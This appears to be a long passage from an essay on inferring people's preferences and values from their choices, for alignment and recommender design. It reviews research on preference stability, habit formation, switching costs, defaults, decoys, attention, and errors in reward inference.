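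Defenders of stable preferences can reply that the stability is in something more general than a single choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* has a model of how this could work. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Ines might judge the football fun and the election report informative on every evening of the year. Fun counts for more at nine o'clock after a long day, but she might tap the report on the eve of an election, even though neither judgement has changed.

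The model also allows for choices in which a person finds neither option better but does not regard them as equal. Someone may face such a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. If she moves, a log of her decision will look like any other, and an analyst will infer a preference she did not have.

If an analyst can always attribute a changed choice to changed weights, no behaviour could count against stable preferences. The claim that preferences are stable therefore needs a testable prediction, and the natural one is that some measures of a person will stay the same when researchers repeat them later.

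### Asking the same people again

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults complete 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about attitudes to risk, others asked how often people did risky things such as smoking, and others were games with real money at stake. A subsample of 109 people repeated the measures six months later. A general factor they extracted mainly from the self-reports was highly stable over that period. Results from the games were much less stable and correlated only weakly with the questionnaires.

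People's descriptions of themselves were more stable than their choices, the opposite of what a proponent of revealed preference would expect. Some of this stability may come from people having a fixed view of themselves, whether or not it is accurate. But the general factor was also related to risky activities outside the laboratory, so it can't reflect only self-image. A short game with small stakes may be a noisy way to measure anything.

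Moral judgements also vary. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They asked each person the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

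That is a lot of instability for two weeks in which nothing relevant had changed, and it should worry anyone who collects moral judgements in a single sitting. But most answers stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that people have no moral preferences. A person who finds two patients almost equally deserving will sometimes switch between them even if her principles haven't changed, as the logit model predicts for options with similar utilities.

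### The same shoppers in a supermarket and an experiment

These studies used questions and games that researchers had designed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared an experiment with records that a business keeps anyway. They used a Chinese supermarket chain's loyalty-card data to select 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 took part in the experiment at a nearby branch, where they made 22 decisions about how to split 100 tokens between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, with an equal chance of it being either one, and the exchange rates between tokens and cash varied.

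Chen and colleagues then calculated each person's CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely choices satisfy GARP, once for the tokens and once for the groceries. The averages were almost identical, at 0.941 and 0.946. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in the experiment did not help predict their consistency in the shop. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

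A second experiment, with 302 other customers, tested whether gambling and groceries are just too different. It added two tasks with the same layout, one about sharing money with a stranger and one about buying ham and tomatoes.

| Consistency scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk task and sharing task | 0.41 |
| Risk task and food task | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and food task | 0.25 |
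| Supermarket, different food categories | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of years | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Within the experiment, people who were consistent in one task tended to be consistent in the others. This may be partly because the tasks shared a layout. About a quarter of the participants picked a near-even split in the risk task whenever the two prices were similar. Of these people, 45 per cent did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Chen and colleagues think it more likely that these people applied one rule of thumb to similar screens than that their attitudes to risk and to strangers are connected.

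Supermarket scores from one pair of years correlate at less than 0.2 with scores from another pair, and a measure this unstable could not correlate strongly with anything else. The lack of correlation between shop and experiment may therefore reflect noisy measurement as much as a real difference between the settings. Shoppers had no assigned budget for meat and vegetables, so Chen and colleagues had to construct one from each month's spending, and the "price of meat" was an average over whatever cuts the customer had bought. They repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables and got similar results, which removes part of the concern about these budget and price estimates.

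Another test checked whether each person's choices were more consistent than random reshufflings of that person's own spending shares. By this test, 77 per cent of participants came close to maximising utility in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did so in the supermarket. The average CCEIs were almost equal, so a developer who compared only those scores would have missed the difference.

The study measured whether consistency carries over from one setting to another, not whether tastes do. A shopper could like the same foods for twenty years and still buy carelessly. In the shop, customers' spring choices fitted poorly with their autumn and winter choices, and in spring they shifted towards vegetables. Chen and colleagues suggest that vegetables are fresher then, or that people make resolutions at Chinese New Year. A lasting taste for fresh food would produce this pattern, but an analyst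 who pooled all the months would record it as a failure of rationality.

The correlations within the supermarket data also rose substantially when Chen and colleagues assumed more about the form of people's preferences, for example that people buy more of both foods when they have more to spend. This fits the idea that stability appears at a more general level, but part of that stability comes from the analyst's assumptions.

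A score that a developer calculates from logs of one activity doesn't show that a person's choices are trustworthy in another. A preference inferred from how someone uses a video app at night needs a fresh check before a system applies it to, say, job adverts.

### What people endorse and seldom choose

Even a stable preference might not be a value, since Ines could keep tapping football for years while caring more about being informed. Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that economists define preference by choice and then treat it as a measure of the chooser's benefit, which leaves no way to describe someone who knowingly acts against her own interest out of duty. This approach also has trouble with someone who endorses something but seldom does it.

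In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is the concept of preference itself. A preference ordering can reflect anything that affects behaviour, including impulse, addiction and passing fads. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

Economists have tried to filter out the unwanted influences, for instance by ignoring choices that people make while addicted, or by asking what a fully informed person would prefer. Edelman and colleagues reply that these filters depend on judgements from outside the theory. A set of choices doesn't determine which conditions should disqualify a choice or how much information counts as full. This objection seems hard to answer, because an analyst who discards Ines's late-night taps as impulsive has already decided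 something about what is good for her.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that preferences are too thin to extend to new cases. We can know that someone prefers A to B without knowing why, and the reason determines what she would want when offered C. Values such as honesty or health are "thick" concepts, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, involves working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action advanced that goal, which a weight on some feature of the action won't capture.

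Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent a person's values together with the reasons that connect them. Such a model could record that someone cares about her health in order to be there for her children. An assistant that knew this might suggest a walk with them instead of another hour alone at the gym. The models would also have to separate values from tastes and compulsions. A sceptic will question this step, because the proposal is meant to leave open which values people should hold, but any rule about what can count as a value will exclude something that somebody sincerely cares about. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

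Asking people for their reasons is unreliable because people flatter themselves. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking at length about his love of classical music while a friend opens his Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift. Similarly, people say they want independent bookshops in the town centre and then order their books online. Choices are harder to fake than stated preferences, and a system that relied only on what its users said would recommend classical music that they don't finish.

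Still, 847 hours of Taylor Swift don't prove that a man is pretending when he says he loves classical music. He may play pop while he works and save the concertos for the few evenings when he can listen properly. It would count against him if he had no concert tickets, no recordings, and no irritation when someone talked through the slow movement. A professed value should make some difference to what a person does when the opportunity is good and acting on it requires little sacrifice, even if it rarely determines everyday choices.

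Analysts can use people's choices to check what they say they value, without replacing what they say. An analyst could ask Ines what she cares about and then look at what she does when it should show, such as in the week before an election. If she ignores the election report even then, with the report at the top of the screen and time to read it, her claim to care about being informed looks weak.

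## Habit and the causes of repeated choice

Ines tapped the football clip on all four evenings in her log. If she tapped it because she likes football, a developer can expect her to want football in other settings too. But Monday's tap may have helped cause the later ones, in which case four taps are hardly better evidence of her tastes than one.

Economists call the effect of a past choice on a present one *state dependence*. Sometimes the past choice changes what a person enjoys. Ines watched Monday's highlights, so now she knows the players and wants to see how the season turns out. Sometimes the past choice creates a *switching cost*, such as the effort of finding another subject she likes as much. Sometimes she repeats the choice automatically, tapping the usual clip without considering others.

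### Loyal by chance

In work on employment published in 1981, the economist James Heckman set out the problem of telling state dependence from lasting differences between people. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may itself have damaged their prospects, which would be state dependence, or their prospects may have been poor all along for reasons that the records omit. Temporary jobs would do them lasting good only if unemployment itself were the cause.

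Repeated choices can suggest a preference that does not exist. Suppose a large group of people with no preference between A and B choose between them ten times. Each person makes the first choice at random, then repeats the previous choice with probability 0.9. About 39 per cent of the group (0.9 to the ninth power) will choose the same option all ten times and appear to strongly prefer it, half of them choosing A and half B. If everyone chose by coin toss each time, only 0.2 per cent would choose the same option throughout.

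A consistency test would not detect habit in people who always repeat their first choice. Unless the analyst allows ties, the test fails the 61 per cent who switched at least once and passes the 39 per cent who never did. Its power is therefore only 61 per cent against people with this habit, compared with 99.8 per cent against people who choose by tossing a coin. A logit model without a term for past choices does even worse, because the best-fitting gap in utility between A and B is infinite for someone who chose A all ten times.

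The order of the choices contains some information. Suppose someone chose A five times and B five times. If a fixed taste gave her the same chance of choosing A on every occasion, five As followed by five Bs would be as likely as strict alternation. In the habit group, five As followed by five Bs is about 43 million times as likely as strict alternation.

Runs of the same choice also appear when tastes drift slowly, for instance when someone follows football only during the World Cup. The 39 per cent who never switched have no order of choices to study. Demuynck and Verriest (2012) explain in *I'll never forget my first cigarette* that most statistical tests for habit tend to find it in any aggregate series where neighbouring periods resemble each other, and that by those tests milk has appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

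Habit is easier to distinguish from preference when something interrupts people's usual choice. If everyone in the habit-driven group had to take B once, 90 per cent would take B again the next time, and the split would drift back to nearly even over the following ten choices. People who really preferred A would return to it straight away.

### When past consumption changes present tastes

Habitual behaviour can still be deliberate. In models of *rational habit formation*, past consumption affects today's utility, and people take this into account when they choose. *Healthy Habits* (Rabin, 2011) gives the usual definition, which goes back to Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in 1988. An activity is habit-forming if having done more of it in the past raises the extra utility a person gets from doing it today.

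A habit may or may not be good for the person who has it. Exercise gets less unpleasant with practice and may even become enjoyable. A smoker can enjoy cigarettes less and less but keep smoking because going without becomes more painful. Both records would show someone choosing the activity more often, but an analyst who inferred a growing benefit from that would be wrong about the smoker.

Becker and Murphy assumed that people foresee all this. In support, economists have found that smokers respond to predictable changes in future prices, such as announced tax rises, which someone who ignored the future entirely would not do. Rabin replies that almost any plausible theory of human error also predicts some response, so the finding rules out little besides complete short-sightedness. He cites Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who showed that the same responses are compatible with self-control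 problems serious enough to justify much higher tobacco taxes.

Rabin suspects that people give too much weight to immediate pleasure and underestimate how much today's behaviour will change their later tastes. He is confident that tobacco and alcohol are strongly habit-forming, but says there was remarkably little evidence about eating and exercise.

### Crawford's test on Spanish smokers

Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, worked out how to test rational habit formation without assuming a formula for utility. He starts from the fact that a harmful habit costs more than its price in the shop, because smoking now also lowers the smoker's utility later. In the simplest version the effect lasts for one period, and the price splits into two parts:

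pₜ = p⁰ₜ + p¹ₜ₊₁

Here pₜ is the price of tobacco in period t, p⁰ₜ is what smoking in that period is worth to the smoker at the time, and p¹ₜ₊₁ is the value of its effect on her one period later, which is negative for a harmful habit. All three are discounted for interest. If a packet costs 4 and the later harm amounts to 1, she must value smoking it now at 5. Economists call p⁰ and p¹ *shadow prices* because they are not market prices and an analyst can only infer them from behaviour.

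The analyst then treats last period's smoking as an additional good in this period's basket. The enlarged basket in period s is xₛ, and πₛ is the list of its prices, including the shadow prices and adjusted for the household's impatience. Moving from that basket to period t's basket costs πₛ·(xₜ − xₛ). The analyst adds up these costs over every sequence of periods that ends where it began. If the total is never negative, some well-behaved utility function accounts for the household's spending.

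This resembles Afriat's condition, except that GARP takes the total spent in each period as given. Crawford's model also requires the household to spread its spending sensibly over time, on the assumption that it knows future prices and can borrow and save freely.

The shadow prices are unknown, so the analyst searches for any that satisfy the test's conditions. Once they fix a discount factor, which measures how much a household cares about the next period relative to this one, all the conditions are linear in the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then show whether such prices exist. Crawford repeated the search for discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.005.

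He applied the test to a Spanish survey that recorded households' spending every quarter for up to two years, between 1985 and 1997. He used couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force, and 2,388 of these households bought tobacco. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households without limit. The *life-cycle* model in the table is the version without habits. The last column gives Selten's measure, which corrects the pass rate for the test's power.

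| Model | Pass rate | Power | Selten's measure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 3.9% | 1.1 |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 96.9% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit, one quarter | 24.4% | 75.4% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit, two quarters | 91.3% | 20.2% | 11.5 |
| Habits in all goods, one quarter | 98.5% | 9.1% | 7.6 |

Allowing for a one-quarter tobacco habit raises the pass rate fivefold, but random spending would pass that test 24.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the households did. The improvement is therefore no more than one would expect from loosening the test. GARP's near-perfect pass rate is equally uninformative, because almost any spending would have passed. The two-quarter model does best, although random spending would pass it about four times in five.

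Crawford also found that half of the households that failed the one-quarter test would pass if they were assumed to face a slightly different interest rate, within about half a percentage point of the published average. Since people do borrow at different rates, many failures could come from imprecise data. Among the households that passed, the typical one placed about equal weight on present and past smoking, but this estimate is unreliable because random spending also passes the test easily.

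Demuynck and Verriest tested a different model of habit on the same survey. In it, past smoking builds up a stock that wears off gradually, so a cigarette can affect the smoker in every later quarter, with diminishing effect. They used 671 households that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. With free borrowing, 52.6 per cent passed and the power was 62.4 per cent, which gives a score of 15 points on Selten's measure. The two-quarter model that had done best for Crawford scored −1.7 on the same households.

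These budgets offer some support for habit, but which model of habit looks right depends on which households the researcher selects. Crawford adds that quarterly totals may themselves create the appearance of habit, because a household may make its decisions over shorter periods, and adding up its purchases smooths the record.

### Looking back or looking forward

Ines might watch a short preview on Wednesday and the match highlights on Thursday. Seeing the preview may make the highlights more enjoyable, which is a habit effect. Or she may enjoy the preview because she expects to watch the highlights the next day, which is anticipation.

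In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (2013), Crawford and Polisson prove that spending data cannot distinguish habit from anticipation. In their habit model, utility in each period depends on consumption in that period and in a fixed number of earlier periods. In their anticipation model, it depends on later periods instead of earlier ones. A finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases fits one model if and only if it fits the other.

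The proof works mostly by relabelling. If part of the value Ines gets from viewing depends on Wednesday and Thursday together, an analyst can count that part on Thursday and call it habit, or count it on Wednesday, adjusted for discounting, and call it anticipation. Her total value over time hardly changes, and neither do the choices that maximise it.

With stronger assumptions, an analyst can choose between the explanations. The analyst might restrict the shape of the utility function, or represent habit as an unobserved stock that includes everything the person has ever consumed. An analyst who knew where the record began could also use that, since a new user has no past viewing. These assumptions might be reasonable, but the conclusion that Ines has a habit would then depend partly on them. The result also covers only people with stable tastes and perfect foresight. Distinguishing habit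 from anticipation in people who misjudge the future is a separate problem.

### What sugar is worth to someone who craves it

Governments that tax soft drinks are usually targeting the sugar, so economists try to estimate what shoppers would pay for sugar itself. To do this, they treat each product as a bundle of characteristics. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead*, extends Crawford's method to these bundles. In the extended model, the price of a cereal reflects both what its sugar is worth to the shopper now and how eating it will affect her later. An analyst who ignores habit attributes the whole price to present enjoyment.

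In Auer's worked example, a shopper buys 2 units of sugar in the first period and 3 in the second. If the government taxes sugar at 0.3 per unit in the first period only, she buys 1.8 units in the first period and 2.9 in the second. The tax has expired by the second period, but she wants less sugar because she ate less in the first. A model without habits could correctly estimate the first-period fall, but it would predict no change in the second period and so miss a third of the total reduction.

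Auer tested the idea on two years of cereal purchases by 2,282 households in two American towns. She described each cereal by 23 characteristics, from fibre to brand, and treated sugar and sodium as habit-forming. When the model included habits, 54.7 per cent of households passed, compared with 52.4 per cent when it did not. The difference comes from 53 households that failed without habits and passed with them. No household could have changed in the other direction, because the model without habits is a special case of the one with them.

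Most failures occurred because prices did not fit the 23 characteristics, which had nothing to do with habit, although the mismatch was often small in dollars. Treating every characteristic as habit-forming gave the same pass rate as treating only sugar and sodium that way, and Auer does not claim to have found a sugar habit. Her periods had a median length of 98 days, so a craving that fades within a week would not show up in the data. Stocking up during a sale could also look like habit. Even when a household passes, the data generally fit a range of splits between the value it gets from sugar's present taste and the value of the later effect.

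The same difficulty would arise if a developer estimated how much Ines values football as a characteristic of videos. The estimate might accurately predict which video she taps tonight. But if the app then showed her less football for a month, her interest might fade, and the developer could not predict that with a model that omits the effect of past viewing.

### Routes, insurance plans and phones

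People may repeat a choice without knowing that another would suit them better, which the models so far have not allowed for. In February 2014 a strike closed parts of the London Underground, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found that the strike permanently changed some commuters' behaviour. Around one in 20 kept their new route, according to a 2015 summary by Larcom and colleagues. An analyst who had data only on their earlier journeys would have concluded that these people preferred their old route.

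Sticking with a new route does not prove that it is better, because the people in the 0.9 example also tend to stay wherever they were last pushed. But the effect was stronger for commuters who lived where the Underground map distorts distances more, and blind repetition would not produce that pattern. It suggests that the map had misled these commuters and that they learned from the strike. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the effort of searching for routes fully explains why commuters had not found better ones earlier, and suggest that people experiment too little in normal times. Most commuters did not change their route for good, though, so the study gives no reason to think that most repeated choices are mistakes.

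Health insurance is a more expensive example. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied a large firm that made a major change to the insurance it offered employees. Such changes are useful to researchers because they disrupt a choice that people otherwise leave alone. He found substantial inertia, meaning that employees tended to stay in a plan even when another better suited their tastes, health and attitude to risk.

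*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* also reports strong inertia on California's public insurance exchange, where customers behaved as if leaving their plan cost them 44 per cent of the average premium. In the study's model, removing inertia would cut average premiums by 13.2 per cent and leave each person $902 a year better off.

Helping people to choose does not always benefit them. In the firm Handel studied, better individual choices would have substantially worsened *adverse selection*, in which people who expect high medical bills enroll in the most generous plans and raise the price of those plans. A system that gave each employee the plan she would choose on reflection could therefore damage the insurance market that all the employees rely on.

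People may also repeat a choice that they would rather not make. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 randomised experiment on how much roughly 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some participants received temporary payments for using these less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. When participants could set limits on their own future screen time, their use fell substantially.

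The limits people set on their own screen time are hard to reconcile with the idea that screen time simply reveals what they want. Someone who is content with her evening scrolling has no reason to restrict it in advance. But setting a limit and scrolling are both choices, so the principle that choices reveal preferences doesn't determine which one reflects what a person wants.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the experiment and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This figure depends more on the model than the experimental results do. Self-control problems don't explain the other 69 per cent, so dismissing people's viewing records would be as wrong as taking them at face value. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that habit makes self-control problems worse over time, because an hour of use that someone regrets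 today makes another more likely tomorrow.

### What if switching really is costly?

Much of this inertia may be sensible. Changing health plans may mean filling in forms, learning new rules and perhaps finding another doctor. If that trouble outweighs what a better plan would save, a well-informed person will keep her current plan. Handel's change of terms shows how open the question is. The title of his 2011 working paper refers to "switching costs", a phrase he had replaced with "inertia" by 2013.

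The reply counts against any estimate based only on people's reluctance to switch. A figure such as California's 44 per cent could reflect paperwork, loyalty to a doctor and forgetfulness, which call for different responses. Paperwork is a burden that someone could reduce. A patient values her trust in her doctor, so a system would be wrong to move her to a cheaper plan without considering that trust.

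Further evidence can sometimes distinguish inattention from the trouble of switching. A premium rise does not affect how much trouble it is to change doctors, but a steep one may make an inattentive customer look at the alternatives for the first time. If people become much more willing to switch after such a rise, and the extra money does not fully explain the change, inattention was probably part of the reason they had stayed.

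Switching costs are a less convincing explanation of the phone study's results. Leaving a platform may well mean losing touch with friends, which could keep someone there for years, but that would not explain why the same person wants a limit on their own use next week.

Where switching is actually difficult, the difficulty still affects what an analyst can infer. An employee might think another plan is better than her own and still prefer staying put to a week of paperwork. Her renewals show, at most, that she would rather stay than switch. A developer who wants to recommend plans to new employees needs to know which plan she would pick if both were equally easy to join, and her renewals don't show that. On an app, designers decide how hard it is to leave, so a long record of staying may reflect their choices as much as the user's preferences.

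## How menus, defaults and rankings change choices

An app's designers decide which items appear on the screen, in what order, and what happens if the user does nothing. Each of these decisions can change what Ines taps, even if her tastes stay the same. A *context effect* is a change in someone's choice caused by something she would not count as a reason. Suppose Ines taps the election report when it is at the top but skips it when it is third. If she would agree that its position doesn't affect whether it is worth reading, the change in her choice is a context effect.

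### When a changed menu is a good reason

In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had been another. Her choices violate WARP, since she picks nothing over the apple on the smaller menu and the apple over nothing on the larger one, but she hasn't made a mistake. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

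A menu can also carry information about the options on it. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when a restaurant offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. He may think a kitchen that prepares frog's legs can cook a good steak.

An analyst could make the guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if the description of an option includes every circumstance, each option occurs in only one situation, and past choices offer little guidance about new ones. To decide what belongs in the description, they suggest imagining that somebody else makes the choice. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so colour is part of the option. The order of a list and the time of the choice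 concern the act of choosing, so they are part of the context.

This rule is hard to apply to the guest. Nobody would think her greedy if the host put the last apple on her plate, so her reason for declining it concerns the act of choosing, but she would still stand by that reason. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places.

### Decoys, defaults and framing

Suppose 100 users choose between two subscriptions. Basic costs 4 a month and includes 20 films, while Plus costs 8 and includes 50. Sixty users choose Basic and 40 choose Plus. The app then adds a third plan that costs 9 and includes 45 films. This plan is a *decoy*, an option that is plainly worse than one of the others (here Plus) but not the rest. Two users now choose the decoy, 35 choose Basic and 63 choose Plus.

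These figures are invented, but marketing researchers have found the pattern many times, according to *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012). Random utility models can't explain it. In these models an option's utility doesn't depend on the menu, so a new plan can take buyers away from Plus but can never bring it more. A developer who fitted a logit model to the choices from each menu would conclude from the first that most users prefer Basic and from the second that most prefer Plus. Decoys can also cancel each other out. In a 2009 experiment by Teppan and Felfernig, people who saw a decoy for each of two options chose as if there were no decoys.

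A *default* is what people get if they do nothing. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 per cent were in the plan. Enrolment rose by at least 50 percentage points at every company. If the employees hired before and after the change were alike, then for at least half of them the default alone would have determined whether they were in the plan.

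Some people accept a default because they intend to switch but keep postponing it, and others because they take it as advice. Inertia then keeps them on the default. Three of the four firms added large contributions to whatever employees saved, so it is unlikely that most of the employees who had not signed up had decided against saving.

*Framing* changes how options look without changing what they are. Two firms offered employees who had not joined the savings plan one ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments. Employees could still choose any of the original combinations, but participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. Some employees might consider the saved effort a good reason to join, so not all of the increase is necessarily a context effect.

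### The chance of being seen

People can only choose what they notice. Choice data mix up what people like with what they perceive, as Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, observes. For an item in a ranked list, an analyst can write the mixture as a product:

click rate = chance of being seen × chance of being chosen once seen.

Suppose an app shows two items 1,000 times each, always in the same places.

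| Item | Place | Clicks | Click rate | Chance of being seen | Chosen once seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 1 | 270 | 27% | 90% | 30% |
| Election report | 3 | 120 | 12% | 30% | 40% |

The football report gets more than twice as many clicks, but people who see the election report are more likely to choose it. The developer corrects for position by dividing each report's click rate by its chance of being seen, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*.

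The log doesn't record what people looked at, so the developer has to estimate how likely users are to see an item in each position. One way is to move the same clip between positions at random. If a football clip gets 27 per cent of clicks at the top and 9 per cent in third place, users are three times as likely to see the top item, and that ratio is enough to compare items. The moves have to be random because if the app demotes a clip when people tire of it, their waning interest will look like an effect of position.

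The correction doesn't help with Ines's four evenings, because football was at the top every time. It also can't help with an item that nobody saw. If only 1 per cent of users see an item, each click on it gets a weight of 100, so a single accidental tap can distort the item's estimate.

Even with plenty of data, the chance that users see an item may depend on more than its position. If an election report in third place has a striking picture, 60 per cent of users might notice it. Its click rate of 12 per cent would then mean that only 20 per cent of those who saw it chose it, half the estimate corrected for position alone. Users who tap the football story straight away never get to third place, so those who see the election report may be mostly people who don't care for football. And if users take the top place as a recommendation, position also changes the chance that they choose an item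 once they have seen it.

People also pay uneven attention to the attributes of a single item. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment in which he set the value of each attribute, so he knew how participants should weigh them. They reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them what a desirable attribute was worth greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew its value. So if a developer adds "3 minutes" to a video's label and gets more taps, this doesn't necessarily show that users like short videos.

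### Preferences that survive a change of context

Bernheim and Rangel propose to keep only the rankings that no context reverses. Under their criterion, football ranks above the recipe if Ines never chooses the recipe when football is available, whatever the order, default or time of day. Suppose she taps whichever of football and the election report is at the top, but never the recipe when either is on the screen. Football and the report then both rank above the recipe, but the criterion does not rank them against each other.

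The same applies to prices. If someone would pay up to 10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low random number and up to 16 after seeing a high one, then under the criterion they should buy at 9 and refuse at 17, but it does not determine whether they should buy at 13.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs. They accept that some pairs stay unranked. In an example based loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Either choice could better reflect what she wants, and they see no way to tell which from her choices alone. An analyst may exclude some contexts, such as ones that confuse people, but has to justify doing so.

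Each additional context can only remove rankings, so a thorough log may leave very few, while a thin one will leave far too many. The criterion ranks football above everything else Ines was shown over her four evenings.

Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the criterion can be wrong even when the analyst has observed every menu. In their example, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. She ranks four products, from best to worst, as t, x, z, y. The aisle holds two products, and the shop always puts y and z there when it has them. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop adds t last, if there is room.

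| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

A shopper prefers x to y but never buys x when the shop has y, because x is then in the second aisle. When x and y are the only products in stock, she buys y. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore wrongly ranks y above x.

Masatlioglu and colleagues get the right answer by assuming that removing an item someone hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, because deleting something from page two leaves page one as it was. If removing an item she didn't choose changes her choice, she must have noticed that item and passed it over, so she prefers her original choice to it. In the table, she switches from z to x when y runs out, so she prefers z to y. When z runs out as well, she switches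 from x to t, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

The method can infer preferences only from choices that look inconsistent. If someone's choices satisfy WARP, she may have compared every option or noticed only the ones she chose, and the data fit both explanations. Ines's perfectly regular football taps are ambiguous in this way. In the decoy example, if a single user switched from Basic to Plus when the third plan appeared, we could infer that she prefers Plus to the decoy, unsurprisingly, but not whether she prefers Plus to Basic.

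The assumption about attention can also fail. If a shopper is overwhelmed by thirty jams and buys nothing, but buys strawberry when there are only ten, then removing jams one at a time will at some point change her choice from nothing to strawberry. The method would then imply that she prefers buying nothing to buying the jam just removed, when only the number of jams mattered. The method also requires removing items one at a time while keeping the rest of the screen fixed, and ordinary logs rarely include such changes.

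### Inferring a reward from the wrong menu

Developers who estimate a reward function from behaviour usually have to guess which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that guess is wrong. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

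In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose Ines likes short videos. She sees one of 10 minutes and one of 12, and taps the shorter. But the log lists videos of 3, 5 and 10 minutes, because the app recorded two clips that loaded further down the page, where she never scrolled, and failed to record the 12-minute one. A logit model with a term for length will estimate that she prefers long videos, since she chose the longest on the list. Adding the missing video to the list would weaken that estimated preference but not reverse it.

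Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between a person's menu of routes and a robot's, in simulations where the robot crosses a grid containing lava. A simulated person demonstrates the best route on her own menu, and the robot infers her reward function using a different menu. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then performs, by the person's true reward function, than it would have with the right menu. Regret averaged 2.06 when each menu contained routes that the other lacked and the best route was only on the robot's menu. When either condition changed, the average fell to 0.23 or about zero.

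The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the high average comes from a few very large regrets among 24 trials, the worst being 24.7. These were toy environments with mostly random menus, so the results are weak evidence of how often inference from an app's logs would fail this badly.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large menu, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. This advice is a problem for a news app, because assuming that Ines considered everything on the page is the same mistake the robot made with the peanuts. Recording which items scrolled into view would be better than assuming a menu of any size.

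### Hurried choices as training data

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms learn more prejudice from hurried choices than from deliberate ones. The researchers asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of recommendations. They randomly assigned each real review a name that signalled the recommender's race and gender, so the name had no connection with the film. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, and the rest had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds.

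Agan and colleagues found that hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for other participants. They trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the one trained on the other participants' choices ranked them about one place higher.

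A second experiment, with 753 white men, weakens the case. Their own-group preference was 0.5 points when they were hurried and 0.8 when they weren't, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed a larger gap, 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm, by averaging over similar cases, can bring out a bias that noise hides in individual choices. That doesn't explain why hurry made the algorithm more biased but not the people. Ranking also turns tiny differences in predicted clicks into whole places, so chance may account for part of the gap.

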